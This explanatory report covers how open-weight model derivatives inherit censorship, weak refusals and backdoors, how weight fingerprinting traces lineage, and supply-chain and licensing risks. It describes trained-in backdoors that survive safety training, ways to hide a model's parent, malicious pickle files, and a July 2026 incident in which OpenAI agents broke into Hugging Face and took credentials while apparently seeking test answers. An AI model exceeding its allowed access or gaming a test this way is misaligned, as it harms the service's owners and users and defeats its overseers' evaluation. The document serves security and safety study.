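Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and others built on them, and found official Chinese framing in all ten. Abeja's model mentioned the allegations of abuse in Xinjiang but added the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as "developed by Alibaba Cloud" and said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. This is strong evidence of inheritance, since Abeja, a Japanese company, had no obvious reason to make its model answer this way. But the researchers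 asked each question only three times and chose their examples by hand, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

The choice of Chinese base also matters. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a Slovak research institute, asked four Chinese models about 40 subjects in 37 countries and territories. An AI model scored how far each answer drifted into statements about China. On the ten worst subjects, the share of answers with substantial drift was:

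| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The institute reached the models through OpenRouter, so a host's hidden instructions could have affected some answers. Still, the table shows that GLM-5 would look fairly safe to someone who tested it only in English. A developer therefore needs to test a derivative in every language its users speak.

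### Can distillation pass on refusals?

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about Taiwan, human rights and Chinese politics, while DeepSeek's distilled version of that model refused to answer them. The refusals therefore came from its teacher, R1, rather than from the base.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found far fewer refusals. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, either by refusing or by reciting an official position, and gave them to all six of DeepSeek's distilled models. The models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of them. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since Rager and colleagues searched for topics that a model refuses at least half the time, while Naseh and colleagues counted individual prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. But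 Taiwan was a common subject in those prompts, so the difference in method probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

Naseh and colleagues also showed that distillation can pass on censorship through only a few examples. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and to some questions on other Chinese subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a developer who checked only those scores wouldn't notice the censorship.

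### What did R1 1776 change?

In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 meant to answer politically sensitive questions. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model further on 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and mentions a test set of more than 1,000 examples.

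Independent tests gave mixed results. Besides the two studies of refusals, China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) compared the model's answers in English and Chinese.

| Tester | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors | No censored answers |
| Rager and colleagues | The 70-billion-weight version at 16 bits | It answered questions on all ten groups of topics that the 8-bit copy refused |
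| Rager and colleagues | The same version at 8 bits | It refused all ten |
| China Media Project | Perplexity's free version, in English and Chinese | More nuance in English, but Chinese answers were largely unchanged |

These results are compatible because the further training removed most refusals in English but much less of the official framing in Chinese. When asked in Chinese about Taiwan, the model still described the island as having been part of China "since ancient times". China Media Project's later article *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) says that pro-government framing also survives in other "uncensored" versions of R1. Removing refusals also doesn't guarantee correct answers. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

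The 8-bit result is surprising because 8-bit copies normally behave almost exactly like the original. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning changed many weights by less than the rounding step. Suppose the step is 0.003 and fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.120 to 0.121. Both values round to 0.120, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, the old behaviour can return. Perplexity's service ran the 8-bit version until the company fixed the problem in April 2025, so customers were using a different model from the one the company had evaluated.

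### Safety training, security weaknesses and planted behaviour

Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that the maker wanted to keep. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons. If someone then fine-tunes the model on data that contains no such requests, nothing in the new training rewards it for refusing them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless data made refusals somewhat less reliable, while harmful data could remove most of them. Makers therefore need to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the base model passed them.

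Derivatives can also inherit weak refusals. Colville and colleagues got dangerous information out of Qwen2.5 with simple tricks, and Abeja's model had the same weakness. Qwen3 resisted most of these tricks, at least in English.

Weaknesses in the code a model writes are harder to spot. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive subject, such as Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. Those tests covered R1 itself, so they don't show whether models built on it have the same problem.

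A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. (A malicious file, by contrast, attacks the computer that opens it.) In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way to remove a backdoor from a suspect base model.

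### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat".

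In the original experiments, the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar pattern with a useful skill, letter counting. The researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. A student from the same Qwen base gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting, and 32.5 points in a second set-up. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%). A student trained on the original Qwen's answers also gained nothing.

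A little algebra shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights W₀ and the teacher's training adds a small change D. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the base's by about JD, where J records how strongly each weight affects that output. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference from the teacher's output, one training step changes its weights by

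ηJᵀJD

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes in the same direction as D, multiply the two together:

D · (ηJᵀJD) = η|JD|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, where b controls its preference for cats. On number prompts, its output is a + 0.2b. The base has a = 1 and b = 0, and the teacher has a = 1 and b = 1, so the base outputs 1.0 and the teacher outputs 1.2. A student that starts from the base and learns to output 1.2 ends up with a ≈ 1.19 and b ≈ 0.04. Its preference for cats has increased slightly, even though the word never appeared in its training data. In a model with a different base, the weight in b's position may have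 a different function, which is also why merging unrelated models fails. There is then no particular reason for learning to match the numbers to change the model's preference for cats.

The algebra doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. With a LoRA adapter of rank 32, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they left out the system prompt used in training, which told the model that it was Qwen. The effect also weakened at very low and very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

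Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student needs the same internal structures to connect the numbers with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal is weaker between different models, but didn't find that it is always absent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data and sizes. A shared base thus makes the effect more likely, but different bases don't rule it out.

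Reading the training data may not show makers of derivatives what a student model will learn from it. This matters most when the student and teacher share a base model, as when someone distils one Qwen derivative into another.

### Do models with the same base make the same mistakes?

Inherited flaws matter more when many organisations depend on the same base. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed what happens when decision-makers all use the same algorithm. In one example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. Each can rank applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own recruiter. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, so each firm does better by using it. But if both use it, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With separate recruiters, the second firm has an independent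 opinion, and its favourite is often still available. That independence can outweigh the algorithm's extra accuracy, so the two firms together can make worse hires even though each chose the better tool.

Shared errors also affect applicants. Suppose two screeners each wrongly reject 10% of suitable people. If their errors are independent, both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If their errors are identical, both reject the same 10%. For errors in between, with correlation ρ, the share that both reject is

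0.01 + 0.09ρ

| Correlation of errors | Wrongly rejected by both | Wrongly rejected by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The total number of wrong rejections is the same in every row, but correlation concentrates them on fewer people, who then have no alternative.

Copies of one model come close to the bottom row. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies answering the same forecasting questions. For the two screeners, that would mean wrongly rejecting 7.1% of suitable people twice. It also means that asking ten copies is worth little more than asking one. The number of independent forecasters that would be equally useful is about

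10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

Models derived separately from one base should differ more than copies of a single model do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points to this rate and sharing a developer added 6.6. Models with the same architecture don't always share a base, because developers can train an architecture from scratch, so the effect of a shared base may be larger. On another leaderboard, where the average agreement was 60%, a Llama model for images and text gave the same wrong answer as the related text-only Llama on 97% of the questions both got wrong.

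Choosing models with different bases helps, but their errors are still far from independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even when different companies made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting developers or model families can overstate diversity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably exaggerate the problem, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

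### How harmful are shared errors?

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would necessarily get no interviews. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms had chosen independently at random. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

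The results were different in a second simulation, where firms had to fill 30 jobs from 60 applicants. The number of people hired didn't depend on how many models the firms used. When all firms shared one model, the people hired got jobs they preferred, because the same applicants received several offers and could choose. Firms did worse, since the best applicants were less likely to be hired. Firms did best with the newest models because these were more accurate, even though their errors were more similar than those of randomly selected models.

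Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 argument. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Both papers study markets like hiring, so they are less reassuring about uses where a second opinion is meant to catch errors. If a company uses one Qwen derivative to write code and another to check it, both can miss the same flaw because they share a blind spot.

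### Do fixes reach derivatives?

A shared base also has an advantage, because one correction could help everyone who uses it. Twenty unrelated models might need twenty separate investigations.

But correcting a base model doesn't correct its derivatives. The maker of each derivative has to do that, and the work depends on the kind of derivative. Someone with a quantized copy can quantize the corrected base for a few dollars. An adapter may load on the corrected base, but its maker needs to test it again because it was trained with the old weights. The maker of a full fine-tune can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, or try adding the difference between the corrected and original base weights to the fine-tune's weights. The second method uses the same arithmetic as merging and may not carry the correction over intact.

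The available examples suggest that many fixes don't spread. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more than 9.5 million downloads in October–November 2025, about half a year after Qwen3 came out with better resistance to dangerous requests. In March 2025, weeks after Perplexity released R1 1776, its modified version of R1, China Media Project found that Nvidia's trial service still offered R1 with no sign of retraining. Nvidia's policy made developers who used the service responsible for adapting the model.

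Corrections reach users more easily when a company hosts the model. When Perplexity fixed its 8-bit service, its customers got the corrected model without doing anything, but people running their own 8-bit copies had to replace them.

Makers can also have good reasons not to move to a newer base. Qwen3 fixed many of Qwen2.5's weak refusals, but Colville and colleagues found that it also repeated official Chinese positions more openly and refused political questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. A company like Abeja would have to accept both changes, or keep the old base and fix the weak refusals itself.

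## Can a user tell where a downloaded model came from and whether it is intact?

A user can often find out which base a model came from, but can't rely on its label alone. On Hugging Face, publishers can leave the "base_model" field empty, and nobody checks what they enter against the weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that over 60% of the hub's models had no documentation and fewer than 30% named a parent. Some of the others are small models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name.

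Horwitz and colleagues want researchers to fill the gaps with a "Model Atlas", a map of all models and the changes that link them. Their first version covers about 63,000 of the 1.5 million models then on the hub. *Model Maps* (2026) traces ancestry by hand from developers' technical reports, but it covers only 15 model families, and most small publishers don't write such reports. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family graph of more than 500 models by comparing their weights, without using documentation.

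### How weights reveal a parent

In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, a program that looks for a model's parents by comparing it with 37 well-known base models. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 GB, but the program downloads only 100 to 300 MB of it, which takes about two minutes. It reads the same positions in every model, so it can compare the samples weight by weight.

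The most direct comparison is the cosine similarity of the two samples. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction perpendicular to the original ones, and the change is r times as large as the original weights. The similarity is then

1 / √(1 + r²)

Changing a model's weights by 5% gives a similarity of 0.999 to the original. For two unrelated models, the positive and negative products of corresponding weights mostly cancel out, so with half a million sampled weights the similarity is typically within about 0.003 of zero. Related models are therefore easy to recognise even after a lot of fine-tuning. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

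The program also makes three comparisons that can work when this one fails. It compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, the small vectors that rescale numbers between layers, and the singular values of the weight matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and they stay the same if someone reorders the matrix's rows or columns. A formula combines all four results into a probability that the models are related.

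### How often would a test accuse the wrong model?

Any such test needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more derivatives but also mislabels more independent models as derivatives. modelDNA names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent every time, with probabilities of 0.94 or more. Among 107 pairs of unrelated models, the highest probability was 0.66, so the program did not wrongly report any pair as related.

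That is a good result from a small test. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, seeing no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.8%. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of bases a program checks. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match and the comparisons were independent, a model with no relatives among the 37 bases would have about a 31% chance of matching at least one. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), whose method also separated related and unrelated pairs perfectly in its tests, lists accidental matches in large registries as a problem that needs more study.

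In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate the false-accusation rate instead of estimating it from examples. They use the fact that the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. If a developer trains a model from random weights, the same model with its units in another order is just as likely to result.

The test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them 99 times and measures again each time. If the models are related, their units already line up, so the original order gives a much higher similarity than the shuffled ones. If they are unrelated, the original order has no advantage and has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity. Someone who calls two models related only when the original order gives the highest similarity will therefore be wrong about 1% of unrelated pairs.

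A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether paired units hold the same position in both models. With only ten units, a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The test found all 69 related pairs, including some in which one model had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base. The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights. Across four tests at four stages of training, the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many. Using the same training data was therefore not enough to make the two models look related.

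Neither method shows which of two related models came first. For that, an investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates.

### What hides a parent?

Some ordinary changes confuse these tests, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can do more.

| Change | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|
| Adding layers | modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers |
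| 4-bit storage in GPTQ or AWQ format | modelDNA can't read the compressed matrices, though it still ranked the right parent first for one GPTQ copy |
| Reordering the units | The model's answers stay the same, but direct comparison of the weights fails |
| Very extensive retraining | It may erase the evidence |
| Distillation | The student has none of the teacher's weights, so there is nothing to find |

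Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for reordered models. In many language models, two matrices in each layer share the same units, so reordering one requires reordering the other in the same way. The test matches units separately in each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but it behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs.

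All of these methods require the weights, so customers can't use them on a product like Cursor's Composer 2, whose maker keeps its weights private.

### Working out what went into a merge

A merge is a weighted sum of its parents' weights, so modelDNA can work backwards to find the proportions. Take the earlier example of a mathematics model and a French model with a common base. Suppose two of their weights are:

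| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics model | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| French model | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Merge | 0.524 | 0.212 |

If a and b are the shares of the mathematics model's and the French model's changes used in the merge, then 0.06a − 0.03b = 0.024 and −0.02a + 0.06b = 0.012. The only solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. modelDNA does the same with about half a million weights and finds the proportions that fit best overall.

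Monarch-7B's creator published its recipe, which combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but labelled the result ambiguous because two of the three models were nearly identical and the merging method had randomly dropped some changes.

The user has to supply a list of possible parents, and a bad list gives misleading answers. For example, AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch-7B, the program assigned that model a share of 1.000. When the list included only older ancestors, the program assigned a share of 0.44 to one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents, although it didn't label AlphaMonarch a merge.

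### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Qwen?

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can make one by copying parts of an ordinary model and training the result further, a method called upcycling.

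Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, a measure of how widely the weights vary, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two models' curves was 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four kinds of attention matrix, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

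Huawei denied the claim the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei said it hadn't made Pangu by further training another company's model. HonestAGI had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Pangu's published code. According to Zhang's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025), Huawei replied that it had followed the open-source licences and kept the required notices. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which is common and doesn't require copying any weights.

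Critics on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations can't establish that two models are related. A curve has only one point per layer, and smooth curves often correlate. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. Yoon and colleagues' own comparison also included pairs within the Qwen family that scored up to 0.9, even though some models differ in size and generation.

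Later tests support part of this criticism. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that the method gives high scores to models with a common base, as it should. But scores for independent models overlapped with those for different-sized models from one series, even around 0.92. (They rescaled the scores, so this may not correspond exactly to Huawei's 0.927.)

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that separates these groups better. It uses the square root of the sum of squared weights in each matrix, which is almost the same as the standard deviation when the weights average about zero. The improvement therefore probably comes from including the feed-forward matrices, which process each token after the attention step. Yoon and colleagues reported that the feed-forward matrices were also very similar in Pangu and Qwen, which strengthens their case a little.

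The evidence justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove that Huawei copied Qwen. A direct comparison of the attention weights, or Zhu and colleagues' second test, would be much more convincing. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute, and that HonestAGI's repository disappeared.

### Reflection 70B

The dispute over Reflection 70B in September 2024 concerned both its performance and its base model. Its developer presented it as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B that beat leading closed models. Outside testers couldn't reproduce the scores with the published weights. When users subtracted known models' weights from Reflection's, the differences suggested that its base was the older Llama 3. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that this comparison showed the claims "didn't hold up".

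Comparing weights could identify the base model, but measuring the model's quality took benchmark tests. Users suspected that the developer's hosted version was a different model altogether, but they could not check this the same way because they did not have the hosted version's weights.

### Files that run code

A model whose label correctly names its parent can still be dangerous to open. For years, most people shared models made with PyTorch, the main software library for training them, in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These instructions can call almost any function, so a malicious file can run a program on the user's computer as soon as they load it. Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default limited the operations it allows when loading these files, but people with older versions or different settings don't have this protection.

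The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, removes the instructions. Each file starts with an index that lists every matrix's name, shape, number type and position, and the rest is just numbers. Loading the file means copying those numbers into memory. (The same index lets modelDNA find the weights it wants without downloading the whole file.)

A repository that uses Safetensors can still be unsafe. Some models come with their own Python code because standard software doesn't support their architecture, and users who run that code have to trust its author. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor trained into the weights, since backdoored weights are still valid numbers.

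### What do scanners find?

Hugging Face and several security companies, including Protect AI, scan uploaded files for viruses and suspicious instructions. In April 2025, Protect AI reported that it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or 3.7% of the repositories. More than half of the models now on the hub were added after that count, so it is a poor guide to the current number.

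Most of these models probably weren't attacks. A scanner may flag a function that an attacker could misuse, even if the publisher included it for a harmless reason. In early 2024, the security company JFrog looked for files with a harmful payload and found about 100.

Scanners also miss some malicious models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner hadn't flagged, because they used an unusual kind of compression. A clean scan is therefore weaker protection than a format that can't run code.

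### Abandoned account names

Programs usually fetch a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the account name and upload a different model under the same model name. Any program that still uses those names then downloads the new owner's files.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in September 2025 that it could register abandoned names and get its own models to run through Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, which still listed the originals. The test doesn't show how often criminals do this.

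Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a repository instead of the latest one. Each version has an identifier calculated from its contents. A new owner can copy the names but can't make different files match the old identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model.

### The July 2026 intrusion

An intruder who gained control of the hub itself could change models without registering any names. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were active there from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). They got in by uploading a dataset that made the hub's own machines run code, a problem similar to that of pickle files.

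Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials that the hub's services use. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it found nothing wrong when it checked its own software packages. A later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. These seemed to contain challenges and solutions for the kind of hacking test that the agents were taking.

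Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened control over what can run on its systems and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes, even at weekends. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the passwords that programs use to reach the hub.

The finding that models were unaffected is plausible, because the agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to change anyone's weights. But it rests on the company's own investigation, which users can't repeat. Someone who wanted to spread a tampered model might have tried harder to hide the changes.

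### Hashes and signatures

Users can check whether a downloaded file is intact with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a user who gets the correct hash from the developer can confirm that the download is identical to the original. But if the hash comes from the same page as the file, an intruder who replaces one may be able to replace the other.

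A digital signature solves this problem. The developer calculates hashes for all the model's files and signs the list with a secret key. Users check the signature with a matching public key, which they can get from somewhere other than the hub. An intruder who replaces the files can't produce a valid signature for the new ones without the secret key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

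A valid signature shows who signed a model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but the signer may still have lied about which models it was derived from, and the model may still behave unsafely.

A model's signature also doesn't cover converted copies. If Google signed Gemma, the signature wouldn't cover Unsloth's quantized copy, because quantization changes every file. Unsloth could sign its own copy, but users would then have to trust Unsloth as well as Google.

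A lineage test can't fill this gap. The 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent, a change of about 6% by the formula above. One fine-tune of Llama 2 scored 0.9998, a change of 2%. Rounding can therefore hide a small fine-tune, including one that adds a backdoor. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that their program can't reliably tell rounding from fine-tuning at 4 bits or fewer. A user who needs to be sure can download the signed original and quantize it themselves.

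## Which licence terms and legal duties pass to the maker of a derivative?

A parent model's licence lets people copy and change its weights on certain conditions, some of which apply to derivatives too. Regulators can also impose duties on someone who changes a model, whatever its licence permits.

### What do the main licences ask?

The MIT licence requires only that anyone who passes on the work, or a substantial part of it, include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed and keep existing attribution notices, and it grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents. Under both licences, people can sell a derivative, keep it private or put their own terms on their changes.

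Meta's Llama 3.3 licence requires anyone who publishes a derivative to include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so it applies to some distilled models that contain none of Llama's weights. Very large companies need separate permission from Meta. Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* gives the threshold as 700 million monthly users. A licence from the Chinese company MiniMax, posted on Hugging Face, has a similar naming rule, with "MiniMax" in place of "Llama".

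Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *moonshot-ai-modified-mit-2025*, was the MIT text plus one condition. A product built on the model or a derivative has to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository keeps this rule, with the new model's name, and adds another for "Model as a Service" businesses. These businesses let others use or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. Such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months.

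The threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from Kimi. A hosting company with sales of $25 million a year would need an agreement even if it expected to earn only $1,000 from a fine-tune of K3. Read literally, the rule covers any commercial use of K3 by that company, including in a product unrelated to hosting. But both rules exempt purely internal use and use through Moonshot's certified partners.

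Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The threshold gives Moonshot some protection from hosts that would otherwise undercut its prices. Forkast mentions revenue shares of up to 30% and says Alibaba was negotiating similar terms. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price, according to Willison (2026).

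GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has a much higher threshold. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote a clause that requires hosting and fine-tuning businesses with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass "Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. They complain that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a small company with a large investor can't be sure whether the rule applies. noze's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the licence works like the MIT licence for an ordinary European company, but doesn't count as open source because some users need Zhipu's approval. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence.

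| Licence | What the publisher of a derivative has to do | Extra condition for large companies |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the notice and licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence, mark changed files and keep notices | None |
| Llama 3.3 | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start the name with "Llama" | Permission from Meta above 700 million monthly users |
| Kimi K3 | Include the notice and licence text | Display "Kimi K3" in large products; hosts above $20 million a year need an agreement |
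| GLM-5.3 | Include the notice and licence text | Hosts above $10 billion a year need to pass a security review |

These conditions add up over generations. Anyone who fine-tunes a fine-tune must comply with the terms of both the original model and the first fine-tune, and anyone who merges models must comply with the terms of all of them. If one of the merged models forbids commercial use, nobody can safely sell the result.

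### How common are these terms?

Hugging Face's summer report covers 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights from the first seven months of 2026. Of these, 59% had an Apache 2.0 licence and 22% an MIT licence, 华尔街见闻 reports. Among American models of that size, 29% had one of these two licences, 41% had custom terms and 30% had no stated licence.

If copyright protects a model's weights, people need permission to copy them, so a maker of derivatives is worse off with no licence than with a restrictive one. Many of the larger American models are conversions of Chinese ones, and leaving the licence field blank doesn't cancel the original's terms.

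The figures probably overstate how permissive the strongest Chinese models are now. Kimi K3's weights came out only at the end of July, and GLM-5.3's in late August. Alibaba then released its Qwen3.8 models under different licences. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the 27-billion-weight version has an Apache licence, but that some businesses with revenue above $50 million a year need a separate licence for the largest model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that this requirement applies to hosting services and coding assistants.

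American developers have instead moved towards more permissive licences. Brand and Lambert write that Google and Meta have both adopted Apache 2.0 for recent language models. But Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists Google's forecasting model TimesFM 3.0 under a non-commercial licence.

### What happens when someone relabels a model?

Derivatives often have a looser licence label than their parents. For example, Meta published Llama 3.3 70B under its own Llama licence, but DeepSeek's distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is labelled MIT. The model card mentions the Llama licence, but a program that reads only the label will miss it.

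Now suppose a software company sees the MIT label, fine-tunes the model to read invoices and publishes it as InvoiceReader-70B. It includes DeepSeek's MIT notice and doesn't mention Llama. This satisfies the MIT licence but not Meta's, because the name doesn't start with "Llama" and the "Built with Llama" notice is missing. (DeepSeek's name for its model doesn't start with "Llama" either.)

DeepSeek can give away the rights to its own changes, but not Meta's rights in Llama. Meta could therefore bring a claim against DeepSeek, anyone who republishes InvoiceReader-70B, and the software company, even if the software company relied on the label in good faith. Someone who only sends invoices to a hosted version copies no weights and mainly risks losing the service.

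The position is less clear for an adapter. Its file contains only the new weights, so its maker has a better argument for choosing the licence. But Meta's naming rule covers any published model made with Llama, and anyone who runs a Llama adapter still needs a licence for Llama itself.

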